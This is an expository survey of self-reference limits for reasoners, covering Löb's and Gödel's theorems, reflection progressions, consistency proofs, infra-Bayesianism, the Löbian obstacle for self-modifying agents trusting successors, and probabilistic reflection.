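*From Lawvere to Brandenburger-Keisler* (Abramsky and Zvesper, 2010) gives a short proof that no model of two people's beliefs about each other is complete for its own first-order language. The model has a set of possible states of mind for Ann and another for Bob. Each state has a list of the other person's states that it leaves open. A state believes a property if every state on its list has that property, and assumes the property if the list also includes every state that has it. A model is complete for a language if, for every property the language can express, some state assumes it. The first-order language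 describes the lists using words such as "and", "not", "every" and "some".

A state of Ann's is mutual if it lists some state of Bob's that also lists it. The language can express "not mutual", so in a complete model some of Bob's states list exactly those states of Ann's that are not mutual. The language can also describe these states of Bob's, so some state of Ann's, x, lists exactly them. If x is not mutual, they all list x, which makes x mutual. If x is mutual, at least one of them lists x, but they list only states that are not mutual, so x is not mutual. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so a complete model is impossible.

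The missing belief can be specific. Bob may well assume that Ann's state is not mutual, but whenever he assumes this, Ann does not believe that he does. *The Sources of Unknowability* compares this to G. E. Moore's puzzle about sentences like "It is raining, but I don't believe it", which can be true but which the speaker cannot sensibly believe.

The proof depends on the word "not". Brandenburger and Keisler built a model that is complete for a language without it, and Abramsky and Zvesper explain that the operations such a language can express have fixed points. But the impossibility holds even without a very rich language. *A Non-Self-Referential Paradox in Epistemic Game Theory* (2016) lists a small set of formulas that suffices, including the one for "not mutual".

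Abramsky and Zvesper also reduce the proof to a version for one person, which is essentially Georg Cantor's proof that a set always has more subsets than members. Suppose each of a reasoner's states has a list of that reasoner's states. No state can list exactly the states that are missing from their own lists, because it would have to be on its own list if and only if it was not. With three states, for example, there are eight possible lists, and the reasoner uses at most three. If a reasoner's language can express that a state is missing from its own list, the reasoner can therefore describe at least one belief about itself that it cannot hold. The theorem does not imply that the reasoner would ever need that belief.

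### Infra-Bayesianism

In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Vanessa Kosoy describes a more practical problem for a Bayesian reasoner that tries to model itself. An agent has to compute with all of its hypotheses, so each one must require less computation than the agent as a whole. Kosoy concludes that the agent is "too big to fit into its own hypothesis space". The recursion theorem does not help, because having its own text does not give the agent the predictions it needs from its hypotheses in time to use them.

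The same problem arises with anything in the world that can predict the agent. The standard guarantees for Bayesian learning assume that one of the hypotheses is true. Demski and Garrabrant warn that without this assumption, probabilities may be badly calibrated, and even an estimate of an average may be arbitrarily wrong.

Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism to deal with this. Its hypotheses are partial descriptions of the world. In the simplest version, a hypothesis is a closed convex set of probability distributions (a credal set), and the agent judges each action by its worst expected result over the set. Suppose a hypothesis only restricts the probability of rain to between 0.3 and 0.45. In the worst case, a ticket that pays $1 if it rains is worth 30 cents, and a ticket that pays $1 if it stays dry is worth 55 cents. Together they are worth $1, more than the 85-cent sum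 of their separate values, because one of them is certain to pay.

In Kosoy's example, every second bit in a sequence, say each odd-numbered one, is 0, and the others can be anything. Before each bit, an agent can bet on 0, bet on 1 or decline, gaining a point if the bet is right and losing one if it is wrong. The hypothesis is the set of all distributions that give probability 1 to every odd-numbered bit being 0. An agent that accepts it bets on 0 at every odd position. It declines at even positions because each bet is certain to lose under some distribution in the set. Over 100 bits, it wins 50 points.

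A Bayesian agent has to give each even-numbered bit a definite probability. Whenever that probability is not one half, a bet looks favourable. If an opponent produces the even bits, and can compute the agent's probabilities and always picks the less likely value, an agent that takes every favourable-looking bet can lose 50 points at the even positions, which cancels its gains at the odd ones. The agent's hypotheses cannot include a full description of this opponent, because using that description would require computing the agent's own probabilities. The infra-Bayesian hypothesis is still true of the opponent's world, because it does not constrain the even bits.

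An infra-Bayesian agent also has to learn from the results which hypothesis is true. It starts with a prior over many sets, such as "the odd bits are all 0" and "the odd bits are all 1". *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) studies this for repeated choices among options with unknown rewards, and looks for algorithms whose expected regret has an upper limit under every hypothesis in a class. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) defines regret by comparison with a learner that knows the true hypothesis but not what an adversary will pick within it. In the example, that learner wins 50 points per 100 bits. This standard is easier to meet than matching the best hypothesis in hindsight, and a lucky guesser could beat it.

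Updating is harder. Kosoy explains that an agent may abandon a plan it had rightly preferred if it simply conditions every distribution in its set on new evidence. Her example is a game against a perfect predictor, which tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it pays the agent $1 million, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $500,000 − $50 = $499,950 on average. But after the coin lands heads, paying looks like a pure loss.

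Infra-Bayesianism therefore adds a number, called an offset, to each distribution. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) identifies this offset as the difference between the method and ordinary credal sets. The offset records value in outcomes that the evidence has ruled out. In the game, the $500,000 expected from tails still counts in favour of paying after the coin lands heads, so the agent keeps to its plan.

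These guarantees apply only if the world fits at least one of the agent's hypotheses, and a hypothesis that fits easily may be of little use. The set of all distributions over the bits fits every possible world, but an agent with only this hypothesis would decline every bet.

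## Formal theories that add trust in themselves

A reasoner that cannot predict all of its own outputs might still try to show that its rules never lead it into error. Formal theories are a good test case because a theory can describe its own rules exactly. Below, T is any theory that contains basic arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list, such as Peano arithmetic (PA). Logicians use the provability predicate Prov to write the arithmetical statement that T proves A as Prov(⌜A⌝), or □A for short.

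T can express several claims about its own reliability. The weakest of the usual three is the consistency statement:

Con(T): not □(0 = 1)

Local reflection, or Rfn(T), is the list of statements □A → A, one for each sentence A. It includes Con(T), since "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" amounts to "T does not prove 0 = 1". Uniform reflection, or RFN(T), applies to formulas with a blank. For each formula A(x), it contains the statement

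for every x, if T proves A(x), then A(x).

Suppose T proves A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on, and also proves that A(n) is provable in T for every number n. Uniform reflection then implies that A(x) holds for every x. Local reflection yields each A(n) separately, and a finite proof can combine only finitely many of them.

### Gödel's second theorem and Löb's theorem

The limits on what T can prove about itself follow from three properties of □:

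1. If T proves A, then T proves □A.
2. T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
3. T proves □A → □□A.

The third is the first one again, carried out inside T.

The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence G for which T proves G ↔ not □G. If T proved G, it would prove □G by the first property and not □G by the equivalence, so it would be inconsistent. A consistent T therefore does not prove G. This argument is elementary enough to formalize in T, so T proves Con(T) → not □G, and hence Con(T) → G. If T also proved Con(T), it would prove G and so be inconsistent. A consistent T therefore does not prove Con(T), which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

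Löb's theorem extends this to every sentence. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) recounts that Leon Henkin had asked about sentences that assert their own provability instead of their unprovability. Such a sentence H satisfies H ↔ □H, but this definition doesn't settle whether H is true. In 1955 Martin Löb answered Henkin's question by showing that, for any sentence A, if T proves □A → A, then T proves A. Since T proves □H → H by definition, it proves H.

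To derive the theorem, suppose that T proves □A → A, and let S be a sentence that amounts to "if this sentence is provable, then A". T then proves each of these lines:

1. S ↔ (□S → A), by the diagonal lemma.
2. □(S → (□S → A)), from line 1 by the first property.
3. □S → (□□S → □A), from line 2 by two uses of the second property.
4. □S → □□S, by the third property.
5. □S → □A, from lines 3 and 4.
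6. □S → A, from line 5 and the assumption that □A → A.
7. S, from lines 1 and 6.
8. □S, from line 7 by the first property.
9. A, from lines 6 and 8.

Taking A to be 0 = 1 gives Gödel's second theorem again. More generally, T proves an instance of local reflection for a sentence only if it already proves that sentence, so these instances yield no new theorems. For example, PA proves "if PA proves 2 + 2 = 4, then 2 + 2 = 4". If PA is consistent, it does not prove "if PA proves 2 + 2 = 5, then 2 + 2 = 5", even though it proves that 2 + 2 is not 5.

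For any given number n, however, T proves that if n codes a proof of A, then A. If n does code such a proof, T proves A, and if it does not, T can verify that it does not. *Provability of Consistency* (Artemov, 2026) calls this explicit reflection and traces it to a suggestion Gödel made in 1938. T can therefore confirm the result of any single proof, but not the results of all its proofs in advance.

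Löb's theorem can also help a reasoner. Suppose two copies of a program play a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each copy can read the other's code, and cooperates if it finds a proof in T that the other will. Let C be the statement that the program cooperates with its copy. T can prove □C → C from the code, so by Löb's theorem T proves C, and both copies cooperate. Ahrenbach cites a version of the theorem by Andrew Critch for programs that can search only for proofs up to some length, which makes this kind of cooperation possible for a bounded reasoner.

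### Two operators without consistent fixed points

The maps from T to T + Con(T) and from T to T + Rfn(T) are reflection operators. A fixed point of either is a theory that already proves everything the operator adds. By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent theory cannot be a fixed point if it contains basic arithmetic and a program can list its theorems. Inconsistent theories are fixed points because they prove every sentence. The set of all true sentences of arithmetic already contains any true sentence an operator could add, but no program can list this set, and by Tarski's theorem no formula of arithmetic defines it.

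The diagonal lemma provides a fixed point, a sentence J that amounts to "T together with this sentence is consistent". The theory T + J has its own consistency as an axiom. But Gödel's second theorem applies to T + J as well, so T + J is inconsistent and J is false. Willard (2020), in *How the Law of Excluded Middle Pertains to the Second Incompleteness Theorem*, credits Stephen Kleene with first noticing how to write such sentences.

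The averaging operator R that Samet studied, by contrast, always has a fixed point on a finite set of states. Being a fixed point of R is also a much weaker requirement, since even the two-state agent that always gives the wrong state the higher probability has an invariant prior. A fixed point of the consistency operator would have to be a theory that proves its own consistency.

The operators can also turn a consistent theory into an inconsistent one. If PA is consistent, then so is the theory PA + not Con(PA), although its last axiom is false. This theory proves that PA is inconsistent, and therefore that it is inconsistent itself, so adding its consistency statement produces a contradiction. If T is sound, everything the operators add is true, so the new theory is sound too. Someone who accepts T because they think it is sound therefore has a reason to accept the additions, but T cannot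 prove its own soundness.

### Turing's progression

If adding Rfn once is safe, a person might add it again. Let T₀ be PA, let T₁ be T₀ + Rfn(T₀), let T₂ be T₁ + Rfn(T₁), and so on. Each later theory proves that the one before it is consistent. A program can also list the union of these theories, T_ω, so T_ω cannot prove its own consistency either, and the process continues with T_(ω+1). The labels are ordinals, which extend counting beyond the finite numbers. The ordinal ω comes after every finite number, ω + 1 comes next, and ω + ω and ω² come much later. Alan Turing introduced progressions of this kind in 1939.

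Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024) explain in *Feferman's completeness theorem* that expressing "T_ω proves A" in arithmetic requires a program that lists the axioms of T_ω, and therefore a program that orders the infinitely many stages. Two programs can produce the same ordering yet lead to theories that prove different sentences.

Turing used this freedom to prove a completeness theorem. If a sentence of the form "every number has property P" is true, and a program can check P for each number, then some way of presenting the ordinal ω + 1 gives a theory that proves the sentence. This seems to solve a large part of mathematics in ω + 1 steps, since many famous conjectures have this form, including Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

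A simplified version of the trick uses a program that lists the axioms of PA one at a time. After each axiom, the program tests whether the next even number is the sum of two primes, and if it finds one that is not, it adds 0 = 1 to the list. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, the program lists exactly the axioms of PA. But PA proves that if the listed theory is consistent, the program never finds a counterexample, so adding the consistency statement in this form also adds the conjecture. Turing's progression begins with the ordinary description of PA, so his version has to put the test in the program that orders the stages, which is why it needs ω + 1.

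To learn from such a proof that the conjecture is true, a reader must first know that the program lists only the intended axioms, which requires already knowing that the conjecture is true. No single presentation works for every sentence, because then one consistent theory that a program can list would prove all true sentences of this form, which Gödel's first theorem rules out.

### Feferman's theorem and its sharp bounds

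Turing conjectured that his progression would eventually prove every true sentence of arithmetic, including those that alternate "for every" and "there is" many times. In 1962 Solomon Feferman proved that this fails for local reflection, but that every true arithmetical sentence follows from iterating uniform reflection along some suitable presentation of an ordinal. His construction uses no ordinal above ω^(ω^(ω+1)).

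Feferman's proof is notoriously difficult. Pakhomov and colleagues give a short one in three steps:

1. For any arithmetical sentence A, they construct a computable ordering L that is a well-order exactly when A is true. (A well-order is one with no infinite descending sequence.) The members of L are finite attempts to build a counterexample to A, and an attempt that could go on forever would give an infinite descent.
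2. Transfinite induction along L, which extends ordinary induction from the whole numbers to L, is enough to prove A.
3. Iterating uniform reflection along L, and then once more, proves transfinite induction along L.

None of these steps assumes that A is true. If A is false, L is not a well-order, and the iterated theory is unsound and still proves A. So a reasoner who wants to rely on the theory has to establish that L is a well-order, which is the same problem as establishing A.

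The same paper determines how far the iteration must go. If a true sentence begins with "for every" and has 2n + 1 alternating groups of quantifiers, an ordering of type ωⁿ + 1 is enough. For example, ω + 1 is enough for a true sentence of the form "for every x there is a y such that for every z…". The bound is sharp, since some true sentence with just 2n groups does not follow along any ordering of type ωⁿ or less. These results allow any computable ordering that PA can prove is linear. For the stricter ordinal notations that Turing and Feferman used, the paper's upper bound is ω^(n+1) + 1.

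Feferman also found single paths through the ordinal notations along which uniform reflection proves every arithmetical truth. According to *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021), identifying such a path is harder than identifying the set of arithmetical truths, and Feferman emphasized that the results have limited significance for knowledge. Iterated reflection is more informative when the ordinals are presented in a natural way. Pakhomov and colleagues note that the number of steps needed to reach a theory then reflects its strength, and logicians use this number to measure that strength.

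### Proving that no short contradiction exists

A bounded reasoner only reads proofs up to some length, so it may not need Con(T). It could use the weaker finite consistency statement Con(T, n), that T has no proof of a contradiction with n symbols or fewer. T can prove any true statement of this kind by checking every string of up to n symbols, but the number of strings grows exponentially with n.

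In 1979 Harvey Friedman asked whether much shorter proofs exist. *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (Pudlák, 2016) reviews the answer. Many theories T, including PA and the standard set theory ZF, can prove Con(T, n) using a number of symbols that is at most a fixed power of n. These proofs use partial truth definitions. By Tarski's theorem, T cannot define truth for all of its sentences, but it can define truth for sentences up to any given level of complexity. A proof of n symbols contains only sentences of limited complexity, so T can show that every line of the proof is true. The last line therefore cannot be 0 = 1, which is false.

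Gödel's argument still sets a minimum length for proofs of Con(T, n). It uses a sentence that amounts to "This sentence has no proof in T of n symbols or fewer". The sentence is true, so every proof of it in T has more than n symbols. It also follows from Con(T, n) by a short argument, so Con(T, n) cannot have a very short proof. Friedman showed that the proof needs at least n^ε symbols for some ε above zero, and Pudlák later raised this bound to about n/(log n)² for one kind of proof system.

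These proofs do little to reassure anyone who doubts T. If T were inconsistent, it would also prove Con(T, n) for every n, and Pudlák says that a consistency proof is useless if it is in a theory we do not already believe to be consistent. A proof in a weaker theory S, which the doubter accepts, would be more reassuring. However, Pudlák conjectures that for every S there is some stronger T for which S has no proofs of Con(T, n) of length polynomial in n. A related conjecture is that any T that proves Con(S) is such a theory. Proving either conjecture would show that P ≠ NP, which explains why they are so hard to settle.

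*The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) considers what this would mean for a sceptic, Ulphia, who finds only the finite statements meaningful. If the conjecture holds for PA and the weak theory she accepts, any proof someone can show her rules out only contradictions much shorter than the proof. Such a proof may not persuade her that looking for a contradiction in PA is a waste of time.

Logical strength does not fully determine the length of finite consistency proofs. Pavel Hrubeš proved that, for suitable theories S and T with T at least as strong as S, there is a true sentence that T cannot prove but that S can safely add as an axiom in a limited sense: for any given length, S has a short proof that the addition produces no contradiction in proofs up to that length.

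### Theories with an "I am consistent" axiom

Dan Willard instead kept the full consistency statement and weakened the theory. Some of his systems contain an axiom that declares the system itself, including that axiom, to be consistent. Such an axiom makes a system inconsistent if the system contains enough arithmetic, as happened with the sentence J. Willard's systems stay consistent because they cannot prove that every two numbers have a product. They can prove that sums always exist, but they treat multiplication only as a relation among three numbers.

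Willard gives an intuitive reason why multiplication matters so much. If we start with 2 and repeatedly add the number to itself, ten steps give 2,048, which has 12 binary digits. If we repeatedly square it instead, ten steps give 2^1024, which has 1,025. Proofs of Gödel's second theorem need a number that encodes a description of how to reach that same number. Repeated squaring produces a number with far more digits than this description requires, but repeated doubling produces one too short to hold it.

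The systems also need a restricted method of proof, called semantic tableau. A tableau proof assumes that the desired theorem is false and splits this assumption into cases until each contains a contradiction. It has no rule for inferring B from A and A → B. The method proves the same theorems as ordinary logic, but some of its proofs are much longer. With this restriction, a system can include suitable translations of PA's theorems of the form "every number has property P". It can also include an axiom stating that no sentence of this form has both a tableau proof and a tableau disproof from the system's axioms. Willard proves that the system is consistent if PA's axioms are true.

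A small change to the proof method can make such a system inconsistent. Tableau proofs can already derive every instance of the law of excluded middle, "A or not A". If every instance also becomes an axiom that a proof can use at any point, the set of theorems stays the same, but a proof of B can now split into a case where A is true and a case where it is false. This lets it combine a proof of A with a proof of A → B at almost no extra length. Many proofs become shorter, and the system becomes inconsistent because its self-referring axiom covers these shorter proofs.

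A system of this kind "proves" its own consistency only because consistency is one of its axioms. Having the axiom is no evidence that it is true, since the inconsistent version has the corresponding axiom too. Willard trusts the consistent version for a reason outside the system, which is that PA proves the weaker system is consistent if PA is, and people generally believe that PA is consistent. The reasoner also has serious practical limits, because it can't treat multiplication as an operation that always gives an answer, and it has no guarantee that covers ordinary chains of inference.

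### Consistency one proof at a time

Sergei Artemov argues that PA can prove its own consistency after all, as long as consistency means what David Hilbert meant by it. In Artemov (2024), in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*, this is an infinite series of statements, one for each derivation D, that D does not contain a contradiction. A proof of the series has two parts: an operation that turns any D into a proof that D is free of contradictions, and a proof that the operation always works. Artemov calls this a selector proof. In symbols, PA proves that

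for every x, s(x) codes a proof in PA that x does not code a proof of 0 = 1.

The operation s uses the same partial truth definitions as Pudlák's short proofs. Given a derivation, s checks how complex its formulas are, picks a partial truth definition that covers them, and shows by induction that every line is true. Since PA proves that 0 = 1 is not true, 0 = 1 cannot be a line of the derivation. More complex derivations require stronger axioms of PA, so no finite set of the axioms is enough for all derivations.

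This does not contradict Gödel's theorem, because PA cannot infer "no x is a proof of 0 = 1" from "for every x, PA proves that x is not a proof of 0 = 1". That step would need uniform reflection. Artemov argues that the first statement, Con(PA), is stronger than the consistency claim Hilbert wanted. PA has non-standard models, which satisfy all its axioms but contain infinite "numbers" as well as the ordinary ones. In some of these models, an infinite number satisfies the formula for "codes a proof of 0 = 1". No real derivation corresponds to such a number, so Artemov considers it irrelevant to consistency.

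Gadsby (2025), in *Properties of Selector Proofs*, does not take a side, but supplies a theorem that makes the case look weaker. Up to some technical conditions, T has a selector proof that a theory W is consistent exactly when T proves

Con(T) → Con(W).

This is trivial if W is T itself. Even PA + not Con(PA), a theory that proves its own inconsistency, therefore has a selector proof of its own consistency. One half of Gadsby's argument shows how little such a proof can require. If x is not a proof in T of 0 = 1, T can verify this by inspection. If it is, T is inconsistent and proves everything, including that x is not a proof of 0 = 1.

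Artemov anticipates this trick and excludes it. A selector must come from a genuine mathematical argument that the theory is consistent, and formalizing that argument then shows only that it used no axioms from outside the theory. Artemov points out that the usual reading of Gödel's theorem also relies on informal judgement, because J. B. Rosser found another formula for consistency that PA can prove, and logicians reject it as contrived. This is a fair reply about definitions, but it means that the assurance comes from the informal argument, which assumes that the axioms of PA are true. The selector also adds little for any given derivation, since anyone can check that it does not end in 0 = 1 by reading its last line.

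Selector proofs are useful for comparing theories. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (Freund and Pakhomov, 2017) uses one to show that if PA is consistent, it remains consistent when certain weakened forms of reflection and consistency are added. Gadsby's theorem sets an upper limit by showing that PA has no selector proof that PA + Con(PA) is consistent.

### Trusting a successor

The limits on self-trust matter in practice for an agent that can build or become another agent. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* is about how an agent can trust that its successors, and theirs, will keep to its goals. In a paper introduced in the post *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied agents that act only on proof. They found a difficulty that they named the Löbian obstacle.

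Suppose the first agent does something only if it can prove in T that the action is good. It is considering whether to build a successor that follows the same rule with the same theory T. It does not know which actions the successor will take, but it can prove this much about each possible action b:

if the successor does b, then □(b is good).

To approve the successor, the first agent needs to prove that if the successor does b, then b is good. The missing step is □(b is good) → b is good, an instance of local reflection for T. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only if it already proves that b is good. So the first agent can approve a successor whose every possible action it has checked in advance, but not one whose judgement it would have to rely on, even if that successor is an exact copy of itself.

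An agent could build a successor that uses a weaker theory. An agent that reasons in T₁₀ of Turing's progression can prove that everything T₉ proves is true, so it can approve an agent that reasons in T₉, which can approve one that reasons in T₈. The agent that reasons in T₀ has no weaker theory left in the series. Starting from T_ω or a later theory only delays this, because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

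*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes ways to avoid this problem. Earlier work contains two constructions of an endless series of agents in which each can justify activating the next and none falls below a chosen level of deductive power. The paper adds a third, based on a special notion of which statements an agent may assert. The problem is also easier if the successor only thinks and does not act, because the first agent can then check each proof it receives before doing anything, and explicit reflection is all it needs. But having to check every proof limits how much a faster successor can help.

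Predicting the successor in detail is not a realistic alternative. Fallenstein and Soares, in *Vingean Reflection*, consider successors far more intelligent than the agent that builds them, and an agent that could foresee all their choices would have little need for them. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, follow Stuart Armstrong's suggestion that Löb's theorem does not apply to probabilistic reasoning. Their agents compare expected utilities rather than demand proof, and an agent trusts its later self if it would not prefer to modify that self.

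Demski and colleagues prove two simple results. The first concerns an agent that chooses its entire policy at once, including its response to every possible observation. If only outward behaviour affects the outcome, the agent never does better by modifying itself to behave differently than by choosing that behaviour directly. It never has to trust a later decision, because it makes none. The second concerns an agent that chooses one response at a time. This agent has no reason to modify itself, provided that whenever some policy is at least as good as its own overall, each response in that policy also looks at least as good by itself. They criticize this condition as "bold and unjustifiable", since the agent comes close to assuming that its decisions are good. Their results avoid the obstacle from Löb's theorem but do not yet explain what the trust should be based on.

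### Weaker axioms for knowledge and belief

Philosophers, economists and computer scientists often model a reasoner with an operator K for "the reasoner knows that" or B for "the reasoner believes that". Ahrenbach observes that the standard axioms give these operators the same three properties as □. The reasoner knows or believes every theorem of the logic, accepts q if it accepts p and p → q, and knows that it knows what it knows, or believes that it believes what it believes. If its language also allows self-referring sentences, the derivation of Löb's theorem works for K and B without changes.

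The standard logic of knowledge has the axiom KA → A, since only truths can be known. The reasoner knows this axiom, so by Löb's theorem it knows every sentence A, including false ones. The standard logic of belief lacks that axiom but requires beliefs to be consistent, so the reasoner never believes 0 = 1. It also believes that it never believes 0 = 1, and Löb's theorem then implies that it does believe 0 = 1.

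Ahrenbach calls a logic Löb-safe if none of its operators leads to this conflict, and proposes two. Both give up the reasoner's awareness of its own state:

| Principle | Standard logics | Löb-safe logics |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever is known is true | yes | yes |
| Beliefs are consistent | yes | yes |
| If it knows A, it knows that it knows A | yes | no |
| If it believes A, it believes that it believes A | yes | no |
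| If it does not believe A, it believes that it does not | yes | no |

The first logic replaces the lost principles with the requirement that a reasoner who believes A does not believe that it fails to know A. The second requires only that the reasoner does not know that it fails to know A. A stronger rule, requiring a reasoner who believes A to believe that it knows A, would restore the third property and with it Löb's theorem.

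The repair is incomplete, because knowledge leads to a contradiction even without Löb's theorem. Let N be a sentence for which N ↔ not KN, roughly "the reasoner does not know this sentence". If the reasoner knew N, then N would be true, and so the reasoner would not know it. Hence the reasoner does not know N, so N is true. This argument uses only the axioms, so N is a theorem. But the reasoner knows every theorem, including N, which is a contradiction. The derivation, called the knower paradox, uses neither of the principles about awareness that Ahrenbach removed. Ahrenbach insists that a logic for human-like reasoners must allow self-referring sentences, so both proposals fail for knowledge by that standard.

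The argument does not apply to belief, because beliefs can be false. But a reasoner may then believe something without believing that it believes it. If belief means certainty, this conflicts with the introspection that Samet's theorem requires, so no Bayesian prior for the reasoner gives such a state positive probability.

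## Probabilities that describe themselves

Löb's theorem applies to a reasoner that either believes a sentence or doesn't. Degrees of belief allow more self-reference, as the liar's fixed point at 1/2 suggests. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed that a reasoner with degrees of belief can know its own probabilities to any desired precision. The result came out of a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* describes it as a loophole in Tarski's theorem, because a language can contain its own "subjective probability" function, though not its own truth predicate.

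### A symbol for the reasoner's own probabilities

We can add a new function symbol, Pr, to the language of a theory T that contains basic arithmetic. Pr(⌜A⌝) stands for the probability that the reasoner gives to the sentence A. Because A may contain Pr, the diagonal lemma implies that some sentences are about their own probability.

The reasoner's actual probabilities are a function P, which is outside the language. P is coherent over T if it gives probability 1 to everything T proves, gives equal probabilities to sentences that T proves equivalent, and satisfies P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B). Any coherent P corresponds to a random procedure for completing T. The procedure goes through all the sentences in a fixed order and, whenever one is still undecided, tosses a suitably weighted coin to choose between adding it and adding its negation. P(A) is the chance that the completed theory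 contains A.

Coherence alone does not connect P with Pr. A coherent reasoner could give A probability 1 and also be certain that Pr(⌜A⌝) = 0, because the axioms of T say nothing about Pr. The natural remedy is to require exact self-knowledge:

if P(A) = r, then P(Pr(⌜A⌝) = r) = 1.

No coherent reasoner can meet this requirement. Yudkowsky's *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013) uses the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%". Formally, it is a sentence W for which T proves

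W ↔ Pr(⌜W⌝) < 0.3.

Suppose P(W) is 0.2. The reasoner is then certain that Pr(⌜W⌝) is 0.2, which makes W true, so P(W) should be 1. The same holds for every value below 0.3. If P(W) is 0.3 or above, the reasoner is certain that W is false, so P(W) should be 0. The requirement therefore gives the function with a jump at 0.3 that has no fixed point.

### The repair

Christiano and colleagues weaken the requirement slightly. For every sentence A of the enlarged language and all rational numbers a and b,

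if a < P(A) < b, then P(a < Pr(⌜A⌝) < b) = 1.

This is the probabilistic reflection schema. It also works in the other direction, except that the endpoints are included. If the reasoner gives any positive probability to a ≤ Pr(⌜A⌝) ≤ b, then a ≤ P(A) ≤ b. If P(A) were above b, for example, the schema would make the reasoner certain that Pr(⌜A⌝) is above b.

Under the schema, P(W) has to be 0.3. If it were lower, the reasoner would be certain that Pr(⌜W⌝) < 0.3 and hence certain of W. If it were higher, the reasoner would be certain that W is false. At 0.3, the schema requires only certainty that Pr(⌜W⌝) is between 0.2999 and 0.3001, between 0.299999 and 0.300001, and so on. The reasoner can still be unsure whether Pr(⌜W⌝) is slightly below 0.3. It gives that a probability of 0.3, because that is when W is true, and gives a probability of 0.7 to Pr(⌜W⌝) being 0.3 or slightly more.

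The inequalities must be strict. If the schema also covered the case a = P(A), a reasoner with P(W) = 0.3 would have to be certain that Pr(⌜W⌝) is at least 0.3, and the contradiction would return.

To show that some P satisfies the schema for all sentences at once, Christiano and colleagues use a version of Kakutani's theorem for infinite lists of numbers. The proof has five steps:

1. Consider the set of all functions P that are coherent over T. Each is an infinite list of numbers from 0 to 1, one for each sentence. The set is convex, because an average of two coherent functions is coherent. It is also closed, non-empty and, in the technical sense that the theorem requires, compact.
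2. For each P, write down every statement of the form a < Pr(⌜A⌝) < b that correctly describes P. Let f(P) be the set of coherent functions Q that give probability 1 to all of these statements. A reasoner with probabilities Q thus believes that Pr behaves like P.
3. f(P) is never empty. Take a model of T, meaning a structure in which its axioms are true, and interpret Pr in it as P. All the statements about P are then true, so the function that gives 1 to the model's true sentences and 0 to its false ones belongs to f(P). f(P) is also convex, since an average of two functions that give a statement probability 1 does so too.
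4. The graph of f is closed. Suppose P₁, P₂, … converge to P, and Q₁, Q₂, … converge to Q, with each Qₙ in f(Pₙ). If a < P(A) < b, then eventually a < Pₙ(A) < b as well. From then on, Qₙ gives probability 1 to a < Pr(⌜A⌝) < b, and so does the limit Q.
5. By Kakutani's theorem, some P belongs to f(P). It gives probability 1 to every such description of itself, which is what the schema requires.

The reflection operator f maps a prior P to a set of priors instead of a single one. For the sentence W, every prior Q in that set has Q(W) = 1 if P(W) is below 0.3, and Q(W) = 0 if P(W) is above 0.3. At exactly 0.3, Q(W) can take any value from 0 to 1, which fills in the jump from 1 to 0.

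### Certain of a slight falsehood

The remaining error is tiny, but it can make the reasoner certain of something false. Let G be a sentence for which T proves

G ↔ Pr(⌜G⌝) < 1.

If P(G) were below 1, the schema would make the reasoner certain that Pr(⌜G⌝) < 1, and therefore certain of G. So P(G) is exactly 1, and the reasoner is wrongly certain that its probability for G is less than 1. In the discussion under *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, one of the paper's authors accepts this limitation and compares it to the programming advice against testing whether two decimal numbers are exactly equal.

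*Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* shows that the error affects what the reasoner believes about the numbers themselves. The reasoner is certain that Pr(⌜G⌝) is below 1, and also that it is above 0.9, above 0.99, and so on. If its probabilities are countably additive, it is certain of all these statements together. No ordinary real number is below 1 but above all of these numbers, so Pr(⌜G⌝) would have to differ from 1 by an infinitesimal. A countably additive reasoner therefore gives probability zero to any set of theories that describe the ordinary numbers and treat Pr as an ordinary function. The same post constructs a measure on those theories that satisfies a version of the schema but is only finitely additive, so being certain of each statement doesn't require being certain of all of them together.

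The schema also gives little guidance about actions the reasoner is certain not to take. A participant in the discussion of Yudkowsky's post imagines a choice between two options. The first pays 10 if a sentence V is false and nothing if V is true. The second always pays 5. V is equivalent to Pr(⌜V⌝) < 0.1, so P(V) is 0.1 and the first option should be worth 9. But suppose the agent is certain that it will take the second. Taking the first then has probability zero, so the schema allows the agent to believe that V would probably be true if it took the first. The first option then looks worth less than 5, so the agent takes the second, as it expected. Yudkowsky says that nobody had yet shown whether the schema overcomes the Löbian obstacle.

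### No program can compute it

Kakutani's theorem gives no method for finding P, and no program can compute any coherent P over a consistent theory with enough arithmetic, whether or not P satisfies the schema.

Suppose a program could approximate P(A) to within 0.1 for every sentence A. Let D be a program that answers "yes" if the approximation is at least 0.5, and "no" otherwise. D answers "yes" to every sentence T proves, since those have probability 1, and "no" to every sentence T refutes. Now take a sentence S equivalent to "D answers 'no' to S". If D answers "no", T can prove that it does and so prove S, which means D should have answered "yes". If D answers "yes", T can prove that it does and so refute S, which means D should have answered "no". So no program can approximate P to within 0.1 for every sentence. The same argument shows that the contrary program's predictor must get it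 wrong.

*A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* describes a distribution P that can be computed with only a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly determines whether any given program halts. An ordinary program can approximate P by revising its estimates forever. Each estimate eventually settles, but there is no general way to tell when it has.

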